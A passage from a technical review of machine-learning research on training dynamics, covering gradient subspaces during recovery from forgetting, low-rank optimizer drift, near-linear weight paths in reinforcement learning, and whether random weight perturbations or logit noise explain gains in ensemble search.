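| All adapter weights | 100% | 0.060 |
| First 5 recovery steps | 62.2% | 0.010 |
| First 10 recovery steps | 75.3% | 0.012 |
| First 20 recovery steps | 87.2% | 0.012 |
| Whole recovery path | 100% | 0.012 |
| Task gradients at the forgotten checkpoint | 14.7% | 0.052 |
| Task gradients before forgetting | 2.3% | 0.009 |
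| Random subspace of the same rank | 0.0% | 0.000 |

The paper's main text gives slightly different figures, about 77% for the first ten steps and under 2% for the subspace measured before forgetting. Either way, the early steps contain far more of the displacement than the task gradients do. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko conclude that the useful directions follow the training path and do not lie in a fixed plane. Random search also worked better in the subspace from the early steps.

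### What the early steps can show

The first ten steps have an advantage in this comparison because they are part of the path they are scored on. If the 50 steps were equally long and all perpendicular to one another, the early steps would give no information about the later ones, but the first ten would still account for 10/50, or 20%, of Δ's squared length. The measured 75% to 77% is well above this baseline, so the early steps predict something about where the path goes.

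They may predict nothing more than a single constant direction. Suppose each step is the sum of the same fixed vector, of length 0.5, and random noise of length 1 perpendicular to everything else. Any two steps then have a cosine of only 0.2. The noise mostly cancels over 50 steps while the fixed part accumulates, and the first *k* steps contain a share of

k(50c² + 1) / [50(kc² + 1)]

where *c* is the length of the fixed part. With c = 0.5, the first 5, 10 and 20 steps contain 60%, 77% and 90% of the displacement, close to the measured 62%, 75% and 87%. A path with no turning at all can therefore produce these results, so high capture by the early steps is not evidence that the useful direction moves.

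The low score of the task gradients is more informative. If the fixed vector in this model were the lost task's average gradient at the forgotten checkpoint, a subspace estimated from 32 minibatches there would contain about 82% of Δ. The measured share was 15%. The gradient may have changed direction soon after recovery began, as Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko believe. The share could also be low because recovery trains on the whole mixture, so part of Δ serves the other task, or because an optimizer such as Adam would move the weights in a different direction from the gradient.

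A second recovery run with different minibatches would give a fairer test. In the constant-direction model, the first ten steps of the second run would contain about 66% of the first run's displacement. If those steps contained almost none of it, most of the original 77% would reflect details of one run.

### The Krylov lemma

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko explain the turning with a short lemma about a quadratic loss,

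L(θ) = ½(θ − θ\*)ᵀH(θ − θ\*)

where θ\* is the minimum and the Hessian H is constant. The gradient at step t is g_t = H(θ_t − θ\*). A gradient descent step with learning rate η subtracts ηg_t from the weights, so the next gradient is

g_{t+1} = g_t − ηHg_t = (I − ηH)g_t

and therefore g_t = (I − ηH)ᵗg₀. The displacement after T steps is −η times the sum of these gradients. Expanding the powers leaves only multiples of g₀, Hg₀, H²g₀ and so on up to Hᵀ⁻¹g₀, where the exponent is T − 1. These vectors span the Krylov subspace. A single fixed direction contains the whole path only if g₀ is an eigenvector of H.

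An example with two weights shows the turning. Suppose the curvature is 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, the weights start one unit from the minimum on each axis, and η is 0.05. The first step moves the weights 0.5 along the steep axis and 0.05 along the flat one, which is 6 degrees from the steep axis. After 100 steps, the total displacement is 1.00 along the steep axis and 0.99 along the flat one, which is 45 degrees from the steep axis. The direction of the first gradient, g₀, contains only 60% of the squared displacement, while g₀ and Hg₀ together span all of it.

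In this example, the gradient changes direction even though the curvature stays constant. The same happens in a linearised network with a squared loss. Its Jacobian is constant, but the gradient still changes direction because the errors that shrink fastest stop contributing to it. The task-gradient subspace can therefore drift while the tangent kernel stays fixed, so the drift does not show that the network has left the linear regime.

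The lemma's claim that recovery is low-dimensional is weak by itself, since the displacement after any T steps lies in the span of those steps. The lemma also implies, more strongly, that one can compute the subspace from g₀ and H before training starts. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tried this with the four vectors g, Hg, H²g and H³g at the forgotten checkpoint, using finite differences for the Hessian products. Their span contained only about 11% of the displacement, less than a fifth of what the span of the first five steps contained.

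Several things could cause this poor result. The Hessian may change during recovery, and four vectors may be too few. Noise also matters, because in the constant-direction model above, a gradient from one minibatch would contain only 19% of Δ. The lemma also assumes plain gradient descent. With Adam, the path would usually leave this subspace at the first step even if the loss were exactly quadratic. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko use the explicit basis only as a diagnostic and treat the early steps as a stand-in for the true Krylov subspace. The evidence that the two match is weak, because the early steps would do well for any path with a steady drift.

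### Drift or sampling noise

Sampling noise could account for much of the fall in overlap from 1.0 to 0.12–0.17, because the starting value of 1.0 comes from comparing an estimate with itself. A split-half check is needed to test this, but Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko do not report one.

The question of drift in the recovery experiment also arises with memory-saving optimizers. Adam stores two running averages for every weight. GaLore, an optimizer introduced in 2024, saves memory by keeping only the leading directions of each weight matrix's gradient, often 128 of them, and recomputing these after a fixed number of steps. GaLore's directions are the singular vectors of one gradient matrix, whereas those in the recovery experiment come from the gradients of many minibatches, so the overlaps in the two cases are not directly comparable.

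In *Ori*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how far these subspaces moved in 10 steps while a 60-million-weight language model trained from scratch. After an early unsettled period, the overlap between subspaces 10 steps apart stayed between 0.55 and 0.75 for ranks of 8, 32 and 128, well above that of random subspaces. They interpreted this as slow, predictable drift and designed an optimizer that follows it with small, frequent updates.

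In *No Subspace to Track*, Thomas (2026) split a batch into two halves at a single training step of a 160-million-weight Pythia model and computed the 128 leading directions from each half. The two subspaces were 72.5% of the maximum possible distance apart. Subspaces from the start and end of a full GaLore interval were 74.2% apart, so nearly all of the apparent movement was present without any training between the two measurements. On average, only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible.

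This happens because the gradient has a few strong directions followed by a long tail of nearly equal ones. A cutoff at 128 falls within this tail, so a slight change in the sample changes which directions are kept. Larger batches help only a little. Averaging 64 gradients would shrink pure noise eightfold, but it shrank the tail only 2.5 to 4 times, which suggests that the tail contains real signal with no natural boundary. Thomas found the same problem in ten language models from several families. Within the Pythia family it worsened with size, as the number of reproducible directions fell from about 50 at 70 million weights to about 21 at 6.9 billion.

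Thomas also reports that each update during training of a one-billion-weight model moved the subspace by about 97% of the maximum. This figure is hard to interpret because two random 128-dimensional subspaces would be only about 89% of the maximum apart in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the model's width. The measurement probably includes rotation of individual directions inside the subspace, which does not change the subspace itself. The comparison of two halves of one batch is better evidence.

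Luo's and Thomas's results may both be right. Thomas's same-step distance corresponds to an overlap of 0.22 to 0.47 on Luo's scale, so Luo's subspaces were more stable, perhaps because of a different model or batch size. The random baseline in *Ori* shows that some structure lasts for 10 steps, but not how much of the remaining gap between 0.55–0.75 and 1 is due to movement. Measuring that would require the same-step overlap from the same training run.

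Better training results do not show whether the useful directions stay the same either. Luo and colleagues report that their optimizer closed up to 69.3% of the gap between earlier low-rank methods and full Adam on a one-billion-weight model. But their optimizer also converts Adam's running averages to the new directions at each update, which may explain some of the gain. Thomas found that a method that combines this conversion with a correction for discarded gradient lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 22.07 to 18.73, while making the subspace steadier had almost no effect.

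GaLore can work without a stable subspace because each training step has to reduce the loss, and steps in many different subspaces can do that. In Thomas's measurements, the 128 directions always held 67% to 73% of the gradient's squared length, although they kept changing.

### Whether training can stay inside a fixed subspace

The evidence for a small set of stable directions is stronger in image classifiers. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, computed the Hessian's leading eigenvectors while training three networks to sort images into ten classes. Early in training, the gradient moved almost entirely into the span of the top ten eigenvectors. After about 100 steps, this span changed little, though individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated within it. The span of the next ten was not similarly stable. Gur-Ari and colleagues used the whole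 training set for these measurements, so minibatch noise cannot explain the difference between the two spans.

They suggested that learning might happen mostly inside this small subspace. To first order, a step along the part of the gradient inside it lowers the loss almost as much as the full step. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by projecting every update onto the leading Hessian directions, and the training loss stopped falling. When they kept only the small remainder of each update instead, training went as well as before. A later version of the paper (2025) reports similar behaviour with momentum and adaptive optimizers. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeats the result for training in which several processors update separate copies of a model and periodically average them.

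A gradient can point mostly along directions that bring no progress because a large enough step overshoots the minimum along them. Take the loss ½(100x² + y²) at x = 0.1 and y = 1. The gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along x. With a learning rate of 0.02, a step moves x from 0.1 to −0.1, which leaves the loss from x unchanged. The same step moves y from 1 to 0.98 and lowers the total loss from 1.00 to 0.98. Keeping only the y part of the step would therefore lower the loss as much as the full step does.

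Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, prove a general version of this result for quadratic losses with noisy gradients. When the steep and flat directions differ enough in curvature, steps along the steep directions raise the expected loss over a range of learning rates, while steps along the flat directions lower it. At a small enough learning rate, steps along either lower the loss, as the first-order argument predicts. The useful directions therefore depend on the step size as well as the checkpoint.

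Other definitions of the subspace give different answers. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) defines it using the derivative of a network's final weights with respect to its initial weights. Along most directions, a small change to the initial weights appears almost unaltered in the final weights, and the paper calls these directions the bulk. Training confined to the bulk made no progress, while training confined to the remaining directions worked about as well as ordinary training. Song and colleagues use "bulk" for the flat directions of the Hessian, so the two results don't contradict each other. The Jacobian result shows that a fixed subspace can be enough for a whole training run, but this subspace can be computed only after the run has finished.

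Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's tests of confined descent gave conflicting results. In the synthetic transformer, 100 steps of ordinary recovery brought accuracy on the lost task to 0.30. Descent confined to the local task-gradient subspace reached 0.10, and descent confined to the subspace measured before forgetting reached 0.07. They treat this as their central evidence against fixed task planes. But in the LoRA runs, descent in the local subspace gained 0.052, nearly as much as the 0.060 from unconfined descent. Descent in the subspaces built from the recovery path gained at most 0.012.

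They discount the LoRA result, arguing that descent behaves erratically in a subspace the gradient has already left and that nobody trains models this way. The first reason does not fit the data well. By their own account, the gradient soon leaves the local subspace, yet descent there almost matched ordinary training. The path subspaces also gave consistent results, with all four between 0.010 and 0.012. The objection applies equally to the synthetic experiment, which they keep, so it would be more consistent to use both results or neither.

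The LoRA result does show that a subspace can contain the displacement without being a good place to train. The subspace of the whole path includes the recovered weights, which have the full gain of 0.060, but descent within it failed to reach them. If the original steps came from an adaptive optimizer, the gradient may be nearly perpendicular to the path, and its projection would be too short to make much progress in 50 steps. Repeating the test with a larger learning rate would check this explanation.

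The amount of training may explain the difference between the two local-subspace results. Soon after a model has lost a task, it can still lower the loss quickly along the steep directions, which dominate the task gradients. Once it has done so, further improvement has to come from flatter directions outside the subspace. Unconfined recovery in the LoRA runs reached an accuracy of only 0.098, so it may have ended before this second phase. Plotting accuracy against training steps in both experiments would show whether the confined runs fall behind at a particular point.

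### Training tasks one after another

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also predict that if a task's subspace drifts while the model trains on something else, finishing one task before starting the next should work badly. They compared nine training schedules on the two LoRA task pairs. Accuracy on the worse of the two tasks was between 41% and 94% for the seven schedules that trained both tasks together, and between 0% and 21% for the two sequential ones.

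Ordinary forgetting would produce the same outcome even if the useful directions did not drift. Suppose two tasks share one weight w, with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². There is only one direction, so it cannot turn. Training on the first task and then the second still moves w from 1 to −1 and raises the first loss from 0 to 4, whereas training on both together leaves w at 0 and each loss at 1. The schedule experiment therefore shows that forgetting occurs, but not whether the subspace moves.

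### Whether the tangent kernel settles

If the tangent kernel stopped changing at some stage of training, each weight direction's effect on the outputs would stay nearly constant from then on. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 finding by Fort and colleagues that a fixed linear kernel can approximate the training path after an early chaotic phase. Experiments by Kwok and colleagues support the division into phases. They trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order after slightly changing one copy's weights. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different low-loss regions. The same change made later had much less effect.

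Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, but stability varied greatly between tasks, and additional pre-training made some language models less stable. This stability is only indirect evidence about the kernel, because two runs can stay close together outside the linear regime.

Some parts of the kernel may change sooner than others. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits a language model's kernel into two terms. One depends on how similar the final activations are for two inputs. The other depends on the gradients of those activations and on the output matrix that turns them into token scores. During reinforcement learning, the output matrix approached its final value faster than any other group of weights, which is a reason to expect the second term to change early. However, Tomihari scaled each group's movement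 to equal 1 at the end of training, so the result shows when the weights changed, not how much.

### Nearly straight paths in reinforcement learning

The best evidence for a lasting direction comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes answers to problems and a program checks whether they are correct. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value during training. For more than 70% of weights, the line explained over 70% of the variance (an R² above 0.7). R² was typically about 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning of the same model. The log-probabilities of tokens in fixed texts were just as linear. The pattern held in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

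A high R² is less remarkable for a training path than for independent measurements, because each position on the path starts from the last. Fitting a line to a random walk with no preferred direction gives an average R² of about 0.44. The supervised runs are therefore about as straight as a random walk, and the reinforcement learning runs are clearly straighter.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, describe the path more compactly, using the single direction that best fits each weight matrix's changes from its starting weights. Movement along this direction grew almost linearly with training time, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. Here too, random walks set a high baseline. In high dimensions, the best single direction accounts for about 81% of a random walk's total squared distance from the start, and the position along it follows a quarter of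 a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.96.

Prediction is a harder test because a random walk's past steps contain no information about its future steps. Wei and colleagues estimated the direction from the first 15% to 20% of training, extrapolated the weights along it, and tested the result on MATH, a set of competition-style math problems.

| Model | Before training | Trained for 500 steps | Predicted from early steps |
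|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% |

Most of the improvement came early. For the smallest model, the weights predicted for step 100 already scored 67.8%, and extending the line to step 500 added 3.8 points. The direction found in the first 75 steps was still useful several times further out. Matching the trained model's accuracy doesn't prove that the predicted weights are close to the trained ones. "One direction" here means one for each weight matrix, or hundreds for a whole model.

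Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the straightness of the paths to noise. The reward covers a whole answer, so the update for any one token is unreliable, and only patterns that recur in many correct answers survive averaging. The remaining drift points in a nearly constant direction. The paths stayed straight with plain gradient descent in place of AdamW and with a learning rate ten times higher, which rules out some simpler explanations. Their mathematical argument for a fixed direction gives less independent support, because it assumes something close to its conclusion, that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities barely change during training.

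If this account is right, the straight paths are compatible with the unstable gradient subspaces that Thomas found. Individual minibatch gradients can point in different directions at every step while their long-run average hardly turns. A subspace built from a few minibatches mostly describes the variation between them, whereas a path accumulates the average. This could also explain the high capture by the first ten recovery steps. However, the direction may not stay constant indefinitely. Wang, Liu and colleagues' weight-prediction method, which matched standard training 6.1 times faster, has to return to real training periodically.

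### Steering vectors at later checkpoints

These results don't show whether a steering vector computed at one checkpoint works at another. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko built and tested each of their vectors on the same model, with no training in between. A steering vector could keep working after the weight directions that produced it have changed, because many different weight changes cause the same activation shift. It could also stop working while those directions stay the same, if training changes how later layers respond to the activation.

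The subliminal learning experiments of Blank and colleagues come close to testing whether a direction found at one checkpoint works at another. The fine-tuned student's activation shift also worked in the original model, so the original model's later layers already responded to that direction in a similar way. But the shift came from comparing the two checkpoints, rather than from one checkpoint alone.

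A direct test would compute a contrastive vector at an early checkpoint and add it to the model at several later ones. At each later checkpoint, the test would compare the early vector's effect with the effects of a freshly computed vector and a random vector of the same length, trying several strengths for all three. Testing several strengths matters because activations often grow during training, so an early vector that has only become too short could be mistaken for one that points the wrong way. Measuring the task-gradient subspace at the same checkpoints, with a same-step control, would show whether directions in weight space and activation space lose their usefulness at the same rate.

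## What random weight perturbations reveal about the neighbourhood of a checkpoint

Random weight changes can also be used to search for a better model. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) reports that this works for large pre-trained models, even though a random direction among billions of weights is almost perpendicular to any particular useful one. The paper concludes that such models lie within a dense "thicket" of weight settings, each better than the original at some task.

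### Guess, check and vote

RandOpt draws 5,000 Gaussian weight changes with a scale σ of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. It tests each changed model on 200 labelled examples of a task and keeps the best 50. For a new question, it runs all 50 models and returns the most common answer. The method uses no gradients, and all the changed models can run at the same time.

The table gives some of the accuracies (in percent) that Gan and Isola report. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, and evolution strategies repeatedly move the weights towards random changes that scored well. USPTO is a set of chemical reactions to classify.

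| Model and task | Original | Original, majority vote | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 39.9 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 12.8 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, USPTO | 27.2 | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |
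| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Countdown | 10.8 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 |

RandOpt has an advantage in this comparison because it takes a vote among 50 answers, while the models trained with GRPO and evolution strategies each give one. When Gan and Isola also used voting with the trained OLMo models, the models' accuracy on Countdown rose to about 79%.

Some of the improvement is in the format of the answers. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B, RandOpt reached 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had solved but written in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong, so most of the gain under strict checking came from format. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker, compared with 79.8% in the paper's main results.

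### Density and specialisation

Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that a random weight change raises a model's score by at least a margin m. They measured it at σ = 0.005 for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that it rose with model size for several margins. With a margin of zero, the share of 500 random changes that matched or beat the original model rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

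At a margin of zero, roughly half of the changed models will match or beat the original by luck if the noise turns some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right. A density of 60% may therefore mean little more than that the noise doesn't harm a large model. The rise at larger margins is better evidence for nearby experts.

The density of 0% for the smallest model on GSM8K also depends on the size of the weight changes. RandOpt used smaller changes and raised that model's accuracy by 14 points, so there must be settings closer to the original weights that perform better than the original, or at least well enough that voting over their answers helps.

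Gan and Isola ranked 500 random weight changes on each of seven tasks to find out whether a change that helps one task helps others. They computed the correlation between each pair of rankings and subtracted the average from 1. The result, called spectral discordance, is 0 if the changes rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are uncorrelated on average. It rose with model size, which they take as evidence that large models are surrounded by specialists, meaning nearby weight settings that do well on some tasks but not others.

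However, rankings on different tasks are also unrelated when the scores differ only by chance. In a small model, noise damages some versions so badly that they score poorly on every task, so the rankings agree. As this shared damage shrinks in larger models, discordance would rise towards 1 even without any specialists. Ranking the changes on two separate halves of the same task's questions would help distinguish specialists from chance, because a specialist should do well on both halves.

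Gan and Isola also looked for the cause of thickets in a small network that continues one-dimensional curves. After they trained it on a mixture of curve types, small random changes to its weights produced many different continuations of a straight line, some better than the original. Small changes to an untrained network produced no good continuations, and a network trained only on straight lines had almost nothing left to improve. Varied training data therefore seem to contribute to thickets, at least in this simple case.

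### The best-of-N theorem

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko give a mathematical reason why random search can work in so many dimensions. They assume that a small weight change δ improves the score by a·δ, where a is the negative gradient of the loss. They then draw N changes whose entries are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, and keep the one with the largest a·δ.

1. For a single draw, a·δ is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is Gaussian too. As before, its mean is zero and its standard deviation is σ‖a‖, whatever the number of weights D.
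2. The best of the N gains is σ‖a‖M, where M is the largest of N independent standard Gaussian numbers. For any positive t, e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(tX) over all N numbers X, and each term has a mean of e^(t²/2). The mean of e^(tM) is therefore at most N e^(t²/2).
3. The exponential of a mean is never larger than the mean of the exponential, so the mean of M is at most (log N)/t + t/2. Setting t = √(2 log N) makes this bound √(2 log N).
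4. For large N, the mean of M comes close to the bound. The chance that one number exceeds c√(2 log N) is about N^(−c²), apart from a factor that changes slowly. If c is below 1, the expected number of draws above this level is about N^(1−c²), which grows without limit, so the best draw almost certainly exceeds it.
5. Let b be the useful direction for another task, and suppose it is perpendicular to a. Then a·δ and b·δ are jointly Gaussian with covariance σ²a·b = 0, which makes them independent. Selecting for a·δ leaves b·δ with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ‖b‖, however large N is.

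The expected gain on the chosen task is thus close to σ‖a‖√(2 log N) for large N. It grows with the number of samples and does not shrink as the model gets larger, while the typical side effect stays the same. For N = 1,000, the formula gives a factor of 3.72, but the exact mean of M is 3.24. If the two gradients are equally long, the side effect is then typically about a third of the gain.

But the gain is tiny for the size of the weight change. With σ = 10⁻⁴ and 500 million weights, a random change has a length of about 2.24, and the best of 1,000 such changes improves the score by about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ times ‖a‖. According to the linear rule, a gradient step of the same length would improve it by 2.24 times ‖a‖, about 6,900 times as much. The rule would probably fail over a step that long, but a gradient step of length 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ would match the random search.

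Random search is inefficient, even though the distribution of M does not depend on the dimension D. Increasing the number of samples N from 1,000 to a million raises the mean of M only from 3.24 to about 4.86. For random search to match the full gradient step, √(2 log N) would have to equal √D, so N would have to be about e^(D/2), a number with more than 100 million digits. Random search also takes more computation, since testing 1,000 changes requires 1,000 forward runs over the examples, while a gradient requires about as much as three.

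The theorem also assumes that the examples used for selection represent the task. In practice, a is the gradient on those examples. On new questions, the expected gain is scaled by the cosine between this gradient and the gradient for the new questions. With only 200 examples, the gain could be much smaller.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tried the search on Qwen2.5-0.5B at σ ≈ 10⁻⁴, where they had found the loss to be nearly linear. The search raised accuracy on held-out BoolQ questions by about 10 points, with little damage to other tasks. The direction of this result agrees with the theorem, but the theorem describes a single perturbed model, and the 10-point gain comes from a vote among several.

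### Searching inside a chosen subspace

Random search can also be used to compare subspaces. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko draw changes of a fixed length ρ in random directions within a subspace U of dimension r. Only the part of a that lies inside U, written P_U a, affects the score. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in r dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/r. If one axis points along P_U a, the typical size of a·δ is therefore

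ρ ‖P_U a‖ / √r

Adding useless directions to U weakens the signal because it increases r but leaves P_U a unchanged. The perturbation has a fixed length, which is spread over more directions as r grows. If σ were fixed for each direction instead, the signal would be σ‖P_U a‖, and useless directions would do no harm until curvature became important.

In the experiments where a model forgets a task and then relearns it, searching the subspace of the early recovery steps raised the synthetic transformer's accuracy on the forgotten task by 0.090. Searching the task-gradient subspace raised it by 0.059 when the gradients came from the checkpoint after forgetting, and by 0.032 when they came from before forgetting. Searching all the weights raised it by 0.003, and searching a random subspace raised it by 0.002.

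For the LoRA adapters, replacing a with the recovery displacement Δ gives a forecast of the signal. The table compares this forecast with the best sample's gain, averaged over six runs. The last two columns are each scaled so that the first row is 1.

| Subspace | Dimensions | Share of Δ's squared length | Gain in accuracy | Forecast, relative | Gain, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 recovery steps | 10 | 77% | 0.165 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
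| Whole recovery path | 16 | 100% | 0.134 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Recovery path and local task gradients | 32 | 100% | 0.055 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Local task gradients | 16 | 15% | 0.023 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The ranking matches the prediction, but the numbers agree less well. The first ten steps should beat the whole path by a factor of √(0.77/10) / √(1/16), or 1.11. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko quote √(16/10), or about 1.26, which ignores the 23% of Δ that the first ten steps miss. The observed factor, 1.23, is closer to their figure, but with six runs the difference means little, and neither subspace came first in the voting results for every run.

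Further down the table, the gains fall much faster than the forecast does. This may be because accuracy does not rise in proportion to the improvement in loss, or because Δ, the result of many steps, points in a different direction from the gradient at the start.

The ranking also adds little to the direct measurement of how much of Δ each subspace contains. The best subspace by this criterion is the line along Δ, with a signal 3.6 times that of the first ten steps, but that line can be found only after the recovery is over. Across about 1,200 individual samples, the gain in accuracy had a correlation of 0.52 with the cosine with Δ and −0.40 with overlap with the local task-gradient subspace. If the samples were pooled from all the subspaces, these correlations may largely reflect the differences between the rows of the table.

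### Moving the noise to the output

In October 2026, Dufour and colleagues published a reply to the thicket account, asking which weights have to change to produce the gains. They don't dispute the gains themselves. With the original code, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct improved by 25.2 points on Countdown, more than the 20.2 first reported.

Changing any single layer recovered much of the improvement, although later layers worked best. When components of the first layer were changed one at a time, matrices that write directly into the residual stream recovered the whole gain, and the query and key matrices, which control where attention is directed, recovered 85% to 89%.

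They then added the noise to the logits instead of the weights. Each ensemble member has its own random number for every token in the vocabulary and adds these same numbers to its logits at every step, for every question. One member might always be slightly more likely to write "so", and another to write "let". Selection and voting work as before.

The table gives their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in percent. The weight and logit searches each drew 1,000 samples, except on Countdown, where the weight search drew 2,000. "Voting alone" takes 50 random answers from the unmodified model and returns the most common one. "Averaged weights" combines the 50 selected weight changes into one model, which answers once.

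| Task | Original | Weight noise | Logit noise | Voting alone | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| ROCStories (story order) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
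| USPTO | 28.6 | 39.4 | 42.7 | 36.3 | 31.9 |

Across four models, logit noise beat weight noise in 13 of 15 comparisons on reasoning tasks and was within 0.6 points in the other two. On the programming, story and chemistry tasks, logit noise was usually worse.

Logit noise's lead over weight noise on MATH-500 is less impressive than it looks, because weight noise reached 80.7% with 5,000 samples. In another comparison with the original prompts, scoring and budget, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task pairs, and each was significantly better on three. It is safer to conclude that logit noise does about as well as weight noise, which is enough to show that the gains do not require changes inside the network.

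The results for voting alone are the strongest evidence against the thicket account. On Countdown, Gan and Isola found that voting raised the original OLMo model's accuracy by only two points, to 66.8%, which made the random weight changes look essential. With the same prompts and scoring, Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% from voting and 91.8% from weight noise. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7. A different temperature in the earlier experiment could explain much of the gap between the two voting results, because voting helps little when the answers hardly vary.

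Selection matters more for weaker models. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, voting alone reached at most 34.3% at any temperature, while weight noise with selection reached 37.4%. On USPTO, the same model scored at most 6.9% with voting and 24.9% with weight noise. But always naming the most common reaction type would score 31.9%. The selected models gave that answer 76% of the time, so a perturbed model can count as a chemistry "expert" because it repeats one answer.

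Selection can work with logit noise because each member keeps the same noise on every question, so a member that did well on the 200 examples has some chance of doing well on new ones. With ordinary sampling, the noise is new each time, so choosing the luckiest samples on old questions has no effect on new ones.

Fixed logit noise is also a weight change, because it amounts to changing or adding a bias in the output layer. The experiment therefore shows that a very small and simple part of the neighbourhood of the weights, with one dimension per token in the vocabulary, is enough to produce most of the gains, not that the neighbourhood is irrelevant. Combining weight and logit noise did no better than using the more effective one alone on nine of 12 model-task pairs, which suggests that both mainly supply variety in the answers.

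Dufour and colleagues ran a related test on DINOv3, an image model with about seven billion weights. They changed its weights at random, trained a new linear classifier on the features of each changed model, and measured accuracy on the group of images classified least accurately. Weight noise improved this accuracy by 1.0 point on satellite images and 0.3 points on Waterbirds, in which the usual link between birds and backgrounds can mislead a classifier. Noise in the class scores improved it by 6.2 and 5.0 points. A fixed correction for how often the model predicts each class improved it by 3.7 and 5.0 points, so most of that benefit came from correcting biased predictions. This is only an indirect test of the thicket account, because it looks for models that suit a kind of image, not a task.

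They state that useful structure may still exist around the weights, but that the gains do not depend on it. Their language experiments also stop at 7 billion weights, while the density measurements go up to 32 billion, where the thicket should be densest.

### The width of the region where a behaviour appears

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose an explanation of thickets based on activations. On their account, a random weight change makes an expert when it happens to shift the activations into the region where the behaviour appears, so wider regions should be easier to hit. They also trained one steering vector per layer for each task. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, these vectors averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA adapters.

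To measure how far a vector can be changed before it loses its effect, researchers trained vectors for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or copying the input, and then rescaled and rotated them. A typical vector kept at least 90% of its effect when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its original length, or when rotated by up to 34 degrees. It kept at least half of its effect when rotated by up to 50 degrees.

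They then drew 300 random weight changes for each model and behaviour, kept the best 20, and checked whether any still improved the behaviour on new examples. A change that did counted as an expert. The search found no experts for the narrowest quarter of regions and at least one in 17% of cases for the widest quarter. In the eight models where the search succeeded at least once, the correlation between region size and expert density was 0.43.

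Gröger and colleagues show only that width and success are correlated. The trained vectors also produced behaviours with wider regions most reliably, so both the width and the experts could reflect how easy a behaviour is for the model. Even among the widest regions, the search failed in 83% of cases, so these regions are hard to describe as dense.

The geometry also counts against the idea that random changes land inside these regions. In a residual stream with 1,000 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with the trained vector, while a rotation of 50 degrees leaves a cosine of 0.64. Random weight changes would almost never come that close unless they shift activations along only a few directions. A simpler explanation is that an expert doesn't need to reach the region. Any improvement counts in the search, so a slight push in the right direction may be enough.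 Comparing the activation shifts from successful weight changes with the trained vectors would test this.

### What a random search can measure

If accuracy responded linearly to the weights, the change −δ would lower it by as much as δ raised it, so at most half of all random changes could improve it. Dufour and colleagues randomly changed single matrices that compute attention and MLP features in the first layer of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and 92% to 98% of the changes improved Countdown accuracy on the selection examples, which a linear effect on accuracy cannot explain. The logits may still respond linearly, because accuracy depends only on which token has the highest logit. But many of the thicket experiments use changes too large for even the logits to respond linearly. At σ = 0.005, the scale of the density measurements, a linear approximation of the logits would miss more than half of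 the token changes in OLMo.

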